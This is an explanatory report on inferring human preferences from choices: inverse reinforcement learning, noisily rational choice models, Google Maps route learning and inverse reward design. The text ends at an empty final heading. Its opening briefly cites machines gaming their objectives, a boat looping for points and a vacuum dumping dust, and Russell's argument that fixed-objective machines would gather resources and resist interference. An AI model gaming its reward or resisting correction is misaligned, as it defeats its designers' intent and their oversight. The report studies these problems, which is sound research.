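# Inferring Human Preferences from Recorded Choices: Inverse Reward Design, Its Limits, and the Incentive to Defer

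## Human choices as evidence: the idea and the basic terms

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have done this with purchases for most of a century. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf (here called the agent) could likewise treat people's choices, words and laws as evidence about what they want, and stay unsure about whatever the evidence leaves open. Inverse reward design, one branch of this work, also treats the objectives that engineers write for machines as evidence.

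Researchers infer preferences from choices because people are bad at writing down what they want. Most AI engineering follows what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model, in which a person specifies an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. The machine gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out. King Midas made this kind of omission when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and didn't exempt his food and his family. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compares the myth to two machines that do very well by their objectives as written: a racing boat in a video game that looped in place collecting points and never won the race, and a vacuum cleaner that throws out its dust to collect more.

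Gaps like these are harmless on a simulated chessboard, where the rules cover everything that can happen. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that they are no longer harmless when machines act in the open world, where there is very little chance of specifying an objective completely. A capable machine with a fixed objective also has an incentive to gather resources and prevent interference, because both help with almost any objective. Russell bases this claim on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements. The closest real case Russell gives is social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks can learn to make users more predictable, and Russell says only that this effect "may be" adding to polarisation.

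The diagnosis also fits some systems better than others. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, said that large language models do not optimise a fixed objective. They learn to imitate people, and Russell worried instead that they will pick up human goals and pursue them on their own account. But developers also train these models on people's comparisons between answers, using a learned reward in place of what people want, which brings back the problem of the wrong objective.

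Russell's alternative, from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, rests on three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines preferences over complete futures and over lotteries between futures. A full statement of human preferences would therefore rank every course the world might take and every gamble among them, which nobody could write out. On Russell's account, uncertainty about these preferences exists whether or not engineers represent it.

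For the third principle, Russell defines behaviour broadly, to include ordinary choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures. This report calls all of it the record. Russell (2017) claimed in slides for a January 2017 conference that there are vast amounts of evidence about what people do and about their attitudes to it. The attitudes matter because deeds alone would mislead. For example, a history of warfare shows people often killing one another, and the laws and sermons of the time show what others thought of the killing.

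The record of human choices is large, but it may not be good evidence of what people want. In *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell makes the same claim about the record's size, then describes humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". More data averages out random mistakes, but it does much less to correct mistakes that people make in the same direction every time. Much of the dispute over inferring preferences from choices is about these systematic mistakes.

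### The basic terms

A *reward function* assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. Here it models what someone prefers. The true reward is what the human wants, and a proxy reward is a stand-in for it that a person wrote down or a machine learned.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the usual model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a version that also fixes the number of steps. For someone driving to work, the states are positions on the map and the actions are turns. The probabilities account for things like traffic, and the reward function measures how much the driver likes each outcome.

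A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the MDP defines the best behaviour for a given reward function but does not specify where that function comes from.

An agent that does not know the reward function can assign a probability to each of several candidates. Its probabilities before it sees any behaviour are the *prior*, and its probabilities afterwards are the *posterior*. The agent calculates the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were true, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1.

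### From preferences to choices

That middle step needs a choice model, an assumed link from what people want to what they do. The simplest model assumes that people always pick the best option, but real people make mistakes. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move, and a machine that assumes perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. In Bayesian terms, perfect rationality gives every mistake a probability of zero, so a single mistake permanently rules out the person's true preferences.

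The usual repair is *noisily rational choice*, which researchers also call the Boltzmann or softmax rule:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The probability that a person picks an option is that option's exponential, exp(β × value), divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options the person had. Better options are exponentially more likely, but worse ones remain possible. With two options, the odds of picking the first are exp(β × (first value − second value)), so the values affect the odds only through their difference.

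The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. If two options differ in value by 1, a person with β = 0.1 picks the better one about 52% of the time, a person with β = 1 about 73%, and a person with β = 3 about 95%.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula from the weak assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available. Of all the patterns of choice that satisfy this assumption, the formula describes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least to it. A wider margin gives a lower β.

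The derivation makes the rule a reasonable default but does not show that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions an alternative common in marketing research, random-utility models, in which a person adds a random error to each option's value and then picks the option with the highest total. The two approaches coincide for one particular distribution of the errors. The paper also argues that accurate inference will need richer models of human limits than either approach provides.

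Practitioners have mostly kept the simple rule. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making and says that standard approaches hold β fixed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers who train a system on pairwise comparisons usually use the same rule with β set to 1.

### Two roads

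Suppose a driver takes either a scenic road or a fast road to work each morning, and the agent considers two hypotheses. Under A, the scenic road is worth 2 to the driver and the fast road 1. Under B, the fast road is worth 2 and the scenic road 1. The agent initially considers A and B equally likely, and β = 1.

One morning the driver takes the scenic road. Under A, the rule gives that choice a probability of e²/(e² + e), about 0.73. Under B, the probability is about 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is exactly e, so the odds on A go from even to about 2.7 to 1. Each additional morning the driver takes the scenic road multiplies the odds by e again.

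| Scenic mornings in a row | Odds on A, β = 1 | Odds on A, β = 0.1 | Odds on A if the driver never knew of the fast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 1.35 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Ten mornings of choices give near-certainty at β = 1 but only weak evidence at β = 0.1. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how careful the driver is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful. An agent that overestimates β treats a careless person's mistakes as evidence of what they want.

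In the last column, the more troubling case, the driver has never heard of the fast road and so would take the other one whatever their values. A and B then predict the ten mornings equally well, so the odds should stay even. But an agent that assumes the driver weighed both roads does the calculation in the second column and gets odds of 22,000 to 1.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give a supermarket example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A shopper notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packet, and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, many errors about the available options did no harm, but the worst led the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

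The agent could partly catch the mistake. If A were true and β were 1, the driver would take the fast road about one morning in four, and the probability of ten scenic mornings out of ten would be only about 4%. If the agent had included "the driver doesn't know the fast road" on its list, with the same prior as A, it would be about 23 times as probable as A after the ten mornings. But a driver who knows both roads and loves the scenic one would also take it every day, so the choices alone don't distinguish ignorance from a strong preference. The agent could distinguish them by asking the driver.

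The 22,000 figure also depends on the driver having made ten separate decisions. If the driver decided once in September and has driven out of habit since, the evidence is closer to that of one decision, worth 2.7 to 1.

### Where the idea came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone. In his theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. This idea, called revealed preference, became a standard tool of economics and has had critics ever since.

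Samuelson's shopper makes one-off choices. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem for behaviour that unfolds over time. Inverse reinforcement learning seeks a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy for a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in an MDP, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. One policy can be optimal for many different reward functions, and this ambiguity remains a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning.

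*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues for learning the reward function rather than copying the policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless. The reward function carries over and at most needs extending to the new states. For example, if a bridge closes, a machine can no longer rely on a list of the driver's usual turns, but it can still use the driver's preference for the coast to choose a route.

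The first algorithms treated the observed behaviour as optimal. Within a few years, several groups had adopted the noisily rational rule for different reasons. Russell and others then modelled the human and the agent as players in a shared game, now called an assistance game, in which the human may actively try to teach the agent.

Inverse reward design followed in 2017. It added the idea that a written reward function is also a piece of behaviour, produced by a fallible person with certain situations in mind. Russell's slides from that January similarly describe the reward signals a machine receives during training as human actions that provide information about the true reward. By 2020, Jeon and colleagues could use one formula to describe demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and written rewards, each as a choice from a set of options.

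### Three questions to keep apart

The formula makes preference inference look like one problem. It is at least three.

To infer preferences from a record far messier than ten mornings of choosing between two roads, an agent has to determine what the options were and how reliably the person chooses among them. It also needs a list of candidate reward functions long enough to include the true one, and a way to compute a posterior over so many candidates.

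No record of choices, however large, can distinguish between explanations that produce the same choice probabilities. In the example, values of 2 and 1 produce exactly the same probabilities as values of 12 and 11. A gap of 1 with β = 1 also produces the same probabilities as a gap of 2 with β = 0.5. This limit has little to do with the quality of the data or the skill of the statistician.

Russell points out that if no further evidence can arrive, the agent's remaining uncertainty makes no difference, so it may as well maximise the average of the candidate reward functions. Suppose the agent now has to pick the road itself. If the candidates are equally likely, each road has an expected reward of 1.5. If the agent can ask the driver first, and the driver answers truthfully, the agent is sure to get 2, so asking raises its expected reward by 0.5.

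After the driver has taken the scenic road on ten mornings, the same calculation gives asking a value of about 0.00005, so an agent that incurs even a small penalty for asking will stop. Stopping is sensible if the driver weighed both roads each time. But if the driver never knew about the fast road, the odds are still even, and the agent stops asking even though the question is worth half a unit.

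## Turning recorded decisions into an estimate of preferences

The two-roads example had only two candidate reward functions, so an agent could update the odds by hand. Real roads differ in length, traffic, surface and scenery, and a driver could weigh these in endless ways. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore starts with a guess at the reward function and improves it step by step. The algorithm works out the behaviour that function predicts, compares the prediction with the record, adjusts the guess, and repeats until the two agree.

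### The loop

Most versions describe each stretch of road by a few measurable features and give each feature a weight. The reward of a route is the weighted sum of its features. Suppose a driver has three routes to work, and the features are minutes of driving and kilometres of coast.

| Route | Minutes | Km of coast | Mornings driven, of 10 | First prediction | After one adjustment | Final prediction |
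|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 0 | 3 | 33% | 22% | 30% |
| Scenic | 25 | 10 | 6 | 33% | 65% | 60% |
| Back roads | 30 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 13% | 10% |

To turn weights into predictions, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole paths:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Σ exp(R(path′))

R(path) is the total reward along a path, and the sum runs over every path from the start to the destination. This is the noisily rational rule again, with whole paths as the options and β multiplied into the weights.

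If both weights start at zero, all three routes are equally likely, and the predicted average trip has 25 minutes of driving and 3.3 km of coast. The driver's actual average is 24 minutes and 6 km. Calculus shows that raising a weight slightly changes the log-probability of the record in proportion to the feature's observed average minus its predicted average, so the weight on minutes should fall and the weight on coast should rise.

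Moving each weight by 0.05 times its gap gives −0.05 per minute and +0.13 per kilometre. The prediction now has slightly too much coast, 6.5 km, which the next round corrects. The loop settles at about −0.11 per minute and +0.12 per kilometre, where the predicted and observed averages match. On this estimate, a kilometre of coast is worth about 1.1 minutes to the driver. The weights also apply to roads the driver has never seen. If a fourth route opened, with 22 minutes of driving and 3 km of coast, the model would predict that the driver takes it about 26% of the time.

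Many patterns of behaviour have the same averages as the record, and the exponential formula describes the one with the highest entropy. Jeon and colleagues justified the rule for single choices in a similar way. Earlier methods looked for a reward under which the observed route beat every alternative by a clear margin. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers moved away from these methods because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and because the features always miss something the person cared about.

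A city has far too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to compute how good each junction is, then forwards from the start to compute how often the predicted driver would use each road. It has to repeat both steps after every adjustment, which is why IRL takes so much computation. Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and according to Rawat and Rust it matched nearly 80% of their paths in a holdout sample.

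The formula must be changed when chance affects what happens next. Applied to whole paths, it treats good luck as something people chose, so it overestimates how much they like risk. A 2010 version by Ziebart and colleagues corrects this by counting only the randomness in the person's own actions.

### Keeping the uncertainty

The loop ends with a single set of weights, which can look more certain than it is. With ten mornings of data, the standard error on the driver's weight for minutes is about 0.12, slightly larger than the weight itself, so the data are only weak evidence that this driver minds a longer trip at all. Ten mornings gave near-certainty in the two-roads example only because the driver made the same choice every time and the agent had just two hypotheses.

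Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps this uncertainty by computing a posterior, as the agent did for the two roads. The number of possible reward functions is usually infinite, so the algorithm approximates the posterior by sampling. It moves repeatedly from one reward function to a neighbouring one, spending more time among those that fit the prior and the data well. An agent that has to decide whether to act or ask needs the spread of the posterior as well as the best estimate.

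The 2007 method also assumes that a person chooses noisily at each junction, rather than among whole routes, and judges each turning by the best route beyond it. Suppose the left turning leads to one road and the right to a fork with two, and all three routes are equally good. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The junction formula gives the left turning one half and each of the right-hand routes one quarter. Rawat and Rust count this as a bias in Bayesian IRL, because a route becomes more probable merely by having fewer branches. But if the two right-hand roads run side by side and the driver thinks of them as one, the junction formula is closer to the truth. Neither formula can be used to determine how the driver groups the routes.

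### The same formula without mistakes

Economists had been solving nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, meaning repeated choices from a short list of options by someone who looks ahead. Rust's 1987 work on it came thirteen years before Ng and Russell's algorithms. Economists wanted the estimates to predict how people would respond to untried policies. In one of Rawat and Rust's examples, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences about cars from choices they made under very high taxes on new ones. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut pollution.

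These are random-utility models for people who look ahead. Economists read the random error as a *taste shock*, an extra amount of value that only the person choosing can see. The driver might be late one morning, or the sun might be out. On this reading nobody makes a mistake, and the choices look random only to someone who can't see the shocks.

Take the earlier driver, for whom the scenic road is worth 2 and the fast road 1. The driver takes the scenic road whenever 2 plus its shock exceeds 1 plus the other road's shock. Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve, so

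P(scenic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 1)/σ)) = exp(2/σ) / (exp(2/σ) + exp(1/σ)),

where σ is the scale of the shocks. This is the noisily rational rule with β = 1/σ. A person whose shocks are large looks just like a person who chooses carelessly.

The match survives when choices have consequences later. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that Gumbel shocks with an average of zero lead to the same equation as a model in which the person likes to randomise. With β = 1, both give

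Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The last term is the expected value of the next choice. Because the two models give the same equations, no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust mention a third way to derive the formula for one-off choices, in which learning about the options takes effort and people decide how much to learn.

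Whether an agent helps the driver by taking over the choice depends on the interpretation. With β = 1, the driver takes the fast road about 27% of the time. If those mornings are mistakes, the driver gets 1.73 on average, and an agent that always picks the scenic road raises this to 2. If they are responses to taste shocks, the driver already gets log(e² + e), about 2.31, by picking whichever road suits the day, and the same agent would lower this to 2. Taking over therefore gains the driver 0.27 in the first case and loses 0.31 in the second, but the driver's record is identical in both.

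The formula's popularity is weak evidence for either story. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and say it is appealing because it reduces computation. They say the same of the assumption that shocks are independent over time. That assumption fails whenever a hidden reason lasts, such as a month of roadworks that the economist doesn't know about.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

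*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest published use of IRL in a real setting. It learns rewards for a worldwide road network of about 200 million states from 110 million training trips. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, and the final training run took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. The main result is a 16% to 24% improvement in route quality.

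"Quality" here means agreement with the routes people drove, and a suggested route counts as correct only if it exactly matches the entire recorded trip. The baseline system picks the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| | Fastest route | Fastest with hand-tuned penalties | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving worldwide, exact match | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
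| Driving worldwide, overlap | 65.4% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Mopeds and scooters in nine metropolitan areas, exact match | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |
| Mopeds and scooters in nine metropolitan areas, overlap | 70.5% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

Overlap is the share of road segments in either route that appear in both. The 16% gain for driving is relative, from 42.8% to 49.6%, so about half of the trips still differ somewhere from the top suggestion. Overlap rose much less, by about three points. None of these figures measures whether travellers were happier with their routes.

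Most of the improvement came from a richer reward function. In the nine test areas, the team's best algorithm matched 45.5% of driving trips when the reward was a weighted sum of road features, and 50.3% when the reward combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment. Changing the choice model mattered far less. The best algorithm assumes that drivers weigh all paths up to a certain distance ahead and only the best route after that, which is a plausible account of how people plan. With the same rich reward function, it matched about 0.2 percentage points more driving trips than the next-best IRL method.

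The adjustments for single road segments also captured things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it has a gate, but the gate never closes and drivers went through it. The algorithm could fit these trips only by giving the gated segment a large positive reward, as if people enjoyed driving on it. In Spokane, it gave a large negative reward to a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Both adjustments improve the routes, but they do so by compensating for errors in the map, which drivers knew about. If the council replaced the gate with a wall, the reward learned for that segment would no longer be useful.

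Learning a reward function is more practical here than copying drivers' turns. The correct turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination, so a copied policy needs a separate entry for every combination of junction and destination, while a reward function needs only one number per turn. Google can compute these numbers once, store them, and find the best route for each request with an ordinary search.

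The result is also narrower than a person's preferences. The destination is given, so the rewards concern only how to get there. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region, and each did worse outside its own region, which suggests that tastes or road conditions differ by place. But they use one reward function for everyone in a region and leave personal ones to future work.

The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, who have usually seen a suggested route already, so some of the recorded choices may reflect the app's earlier advice. The team also removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS or were unusually long. Removing long trips is sensible if they are errors, but it would also remove trips by drivers who chose a longer route for the view. Even after this cleaning, the team expects the system to learn some rewards that don't reflect what users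 want.

### Pushes, words and silences

Besides demonstrating a task, people give evidence about their preferences when they push a robot's arm aside, tell it to avoid the rug, or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues call each of these a *reward-rational choice*. To interpret one, the robot needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a *grounding*, which links each option to something the robot could do. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores the robot's behaviour, not sentences or button presses.

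| What the person did | What they could have done instead | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred one of two behaviours | Preferred the other | The two behaviours |
| Demonstrated a task | Demonstrated it any other way | The demonstration and all other ways of moving |
| Pushed the robot's arm | Pushed it differently, or not at all | The original movement, bent to fit each possible push |
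| Switched the robot off | Left it running | Stopping there, and carrying on as planned |
| Gave an instruction | Given a different instruction | The behaviours consistent with each instruction |
| Scolded the robot | Praised it | What the robot did, and what the person had expected |

Once the robot has both ingredients, it can use the noisily rational rule to update its estimate of what the person wants. Suppose it considers its current plan equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 to the person, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, the person would switch it off 88% of the time if the plan were bad and 12% of the time if it were good. A shutdown therefore moves the odds to about 7.4 to 1 that the plan was bad, and the robot can avoid similar plans in future. If the person was watching, leaving the robot running is also a choice, and it moves the odds just as far the other way. The robot learns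 nothing about the plan from being left on while the person was out of the room.

A robot can also interpret instructions better by considering what else the person could have said. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but the robot can infer that this isn't what the person wants, because someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The robot must interpret scolding carefully too. In experiments that Jeon and colleagues cite, people praised and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so a scolding may mean only that the robot did worse than usual.

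Because the same formula describes all these signals, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a different β for each kind. This assumes that the signals are independent given the reward function, which may be false. For example, a person who has just corrected a robot three times may switch it off out of irritation. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the kind of feedback a person gives as a further choice, so that switching the robot off implies the person decided that correcting it or saying something would not be enough.

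Almost any behaviour can be described as a choice from some set of options, so finding such a description is weak evidence that it is right. The designer must still specify the options and the grounding. This is trivial for comparisons, because the experimenter showed the person exactly two behaviours. For most other signals the designer has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

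### The unbroken vase

A robot can learn something about a person's preferences before it has seen anyone act. Suppose Alice asks a new household robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. A reward function that rewards only reaching the door would send the robot through the vase. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that Alice has been living in the room and the vase is still intact. Relatively few ways of moving around the room would have left it unbroken, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

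Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that someone acted on an unknown reward function for a certain number of steps before the robot arrived. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as the robot finds it. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and someone indifferent to the vase would break it on half of their crossings. If Alice were indifferent, the vase would survive with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If a person who cares always walks around it, finding it intact raises the odds that Alice cares by a factor of about 1,000. If the vase arrived yesterday and she has crossed the room once since, the factor is 2. The robot's conclusion thus depends heavily on its estimate of how long the vase has been there.

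The same reasoning can reveal goals to pursue as well as damage to avoid. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of a basket of apples near an apple tree. Apples don't get into baskets by themselves, so somebody must have wanted them picked. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) uses a house of cards, which nobody would build without caring about it. In both cases, the evidence is that someone made an effort to produce something that would hardly ever happen by itself.

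Adding up every possible history is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to work backwards from a given state by predicting which actions led to it. In a physics simulator, their algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state. The state came from a policy already optimal for that skill, which makes it much cleaner evidence of preferences than the state of a house or a city.

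Inferring preferences from the state of the world is much safer where one person controls the surroundings and could easily have changed them, as in Alice's room. Most of the world doesn't meet those conditions. A polluted river also results from decades of human action, but few people wanted it polluted. To avoid inferring that they did, an agent would have to know that each polluter gained a little and bore almost none of the harm, and that no single person could have cleaned the river.

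### Acts and reactions in text

Writing covers far more of human life than trips or household objects do. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell suggests that machines could build a general prior about human preferences from books and then refine it for each person they meet. People learn about one another in the same way from novels. Novels describe characters' choices and sometimes include their reasons, which are never included in a log of actions.

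Text can also record how others reacted to an act, as Russell's example of wars and sermons showed. Suppose a newspaper describes a man pushing to the front of a bread queue while the others shout at him. A log of movements would show that the man wanted bread quickly. From the newspaper, we also learn that the people behind him cared about taking turns, a preference they had otherwise shown only by standing still. Such evidence matters most for preferences about other people's conduct, because the people who hold them may never have a decision of their own to make.

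However, writers choose what to write down. Newspapers report plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings, and a novelist needs characters who make interesting mistakes. If an agent treats a sentence as one its author chose over others, the sentence is evidence about the author's aims and only indirectly, through those aims, about the people in the story. The agent also has to work out which behaviours a sentence refers to. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a key difficulty even for short instructions to a robot, and it is surely harder for a novel.

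### What is missing from the record

The 80,000 Hours interview also has an example of how much context affects the way we interpret an action. Someone takes money from a cash machine, which looks like an ordinary withdrawal. Then they step back and do it again, so perhaps they are trying to get round the limit on each withdrawal. Then a camera comes into view, and it turns out that they are acting in a film. The machine's log would show only two withdrawals, so nobody could tell from it which explanation was right.

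A record of what someone did rarely shows what they couldn't do, as with the shopper who noticed only the expensive peanuts. *I Know What You Meant (2020)* studies this problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. In one simulated task, a person steers towards a goal and wants to avoid lava but can see only a short way ahead. A robot that assumes the person could have given any demonstration will treat a clumsy path as evidence of what they like. The paper proposes estimating which demonstrations the person could have given, erring towards too few rather than too many. In its simulations, robots that did this were able to infer people's preferences from poor demonstrations.

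It is safer to list too few of the person's options than too many, because the robot treats any option it wrongly includes as one the person rejected, which is false evidence. Omitting a real option usually just means the robot learns less. In the two-roads example, wrongly including the fast road made the robot nearly certain without evidence, whereas leaving it out would have taught the robot nothing.

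The data can also omit what people knew when they made their choices. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for those with high blood pressure. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were poor. An agent that acted on this would give everyone B, which is the wrong treatment for the patients whose doctors seemed to have made mistakes.

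Blood pressure here corresponds to the economists' taste shock, since the doctors saw it and the analyst did not. But it can stay low for hours, which violates the assumption that shocks are independent over time. The method of Benac and colleagues handles this by giving each patient's whole course of treatment its own hidden adjustment to the reward. It first fits one reward function to all patients and holds it fixed. Then it looks for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions close to optimal. The size of these adjustments is an estimate of how much information the analyst is missing, assuming the experts chose well.

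The researchers could check the method in simulated navigation tasks because they knew the answer. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined whether the expert turned left or right, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined them. In a cancer-treatment simulator, the adjustment grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

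They then used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, where clinicians chose to give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both, or neither. With all 14 recorded clinical variables and the time, ordinary IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. The average adjustment was 5.6 with all of these variables and 13.7 with only the time. Adding variables that carried little information about treatment barely changed the 13.7 average.

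Large enough adjustments for each patient could reproduce any series of actions, good or bad, so the rise from 63% to 89% is not evidence that the clinicians were right. The method assumes that the experts were close to optimal, and an analyst who trusted the dataset more than the doctors could read the same gap as the doctors' error. The better evidence is that the adjustments shrink when the algorithm has more of the information that mattered to the decision. Benac and colleagues offer the measure as a warning, so that someone who finds a large gap can collect better data or treat any conclusions with caution. They don't claim to recover the missing facts.

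A method like this can only use recorded decisions. The Google data doesn't include a commuter who knows the way to work and never turns on navigation, or someone who stayed home instead of visiting a friend because every route was bad. Other evidence, such as an unbroken vase or a diary, can sometimes make up for a missing log, but staying home leaves hardly any trace. More trips from the same app would not fill this gap, because they would come from the same kinds of people making the same kinds of journey.

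## Inverse reward design: reading a written objective as a clue

A written objective leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so her reward function favours quick routes and penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice never chose a value for lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary one, and a robot that maximises that function may drive straight in.

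Inverse reward design (IRD) treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. None of her test maps contained lava. On those maps, a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as hers, so she may want the robot to avoid lava. A robot that knows which maps she used can infer this.

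### The design problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the *reward design problem*, which Singh and colleagues formalised in 2010. It has four parts:

- the true reward function, which the designer knows only implicitly;
- a world model, meaning an MDP without its reward function;
- the set of proxy reward functions the designer could write;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each path the robot might take, given a proxy and a world.

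The designer looks for the proxy that leads the robot to earn the most true reward in that world. Singh and colleagues studied robots that plan badly, for which the best proxy can differ from the true reward, whereas in IRD the designer makes the mistakes.

In the inverse problem, the robot has the world model, the set of possible proxies, the agent model and the proxy that the designer wrote. It has to infer the true reward from a space of candidates. To do so, it assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the training world:

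P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

This is the noisily rational rule with proxies as the options. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, each proxy's grounding is the behaviour it produces. Here β measures how well the designer writes reward functions, and at β = 0 the proxy provides no evidence.

The numbers in the proxy matter only through the behaviour they produce in training. Two proxies that send the robot along the same path there are equally good evidence for any candidate, even if their numbers differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech by considering what else the speaker could have said. The fact that Alice didn't mention lava is no clue to what she wants, because mentioning it would not have changed the robot's behaviour on her maps.

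When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is one candidate for the true weights. The proxy produces some behaviour in training, and φ̃ lists the average feature totals of that behaviour, such as the number of grass squares crossed. The product w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is correct. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

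### A map without lava

Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target, one with six squares of dirt and one with four squares that crosses some grass. The robot loses 1 point for every square it enters. It assigns equal probability to every combination of a true weight on grass of −4 or 0 and a true weight on lava of −3, 0 or +3. Alice could have written a proxy that penalises grass by 4 or one that ignores it. She wrote the one with the penalty, which sends the robot along the dirt, and left the weight on lava at 0.

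If Alice minds grass, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −8. With β = 1, the probability that she would write the proxy with the penalty is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), about 0.88. If she doesn't mind grass, the grass route is worth −4 and the probability falls to 0.12. Her proxy therefore raises the odds that she minds grass from even to about 7.4 to 1.

The dirt route contains no grass, so the numerator is e⁻⁶ in both cases. All of the evidence comes from the denominator, which measures how good the behaviour would have been under the proxy she didn't write.

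Neither route crosses lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the numerator nor the denominator. The weights −3, 0 and +3 stay equally likely, even though Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0. Trusting Alice more, by raising β, doesn't change this, because her proxy's lava weight had no effect in training. The robot's posterior for anything absent from the training map is the same as its prior.

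### Two approximations

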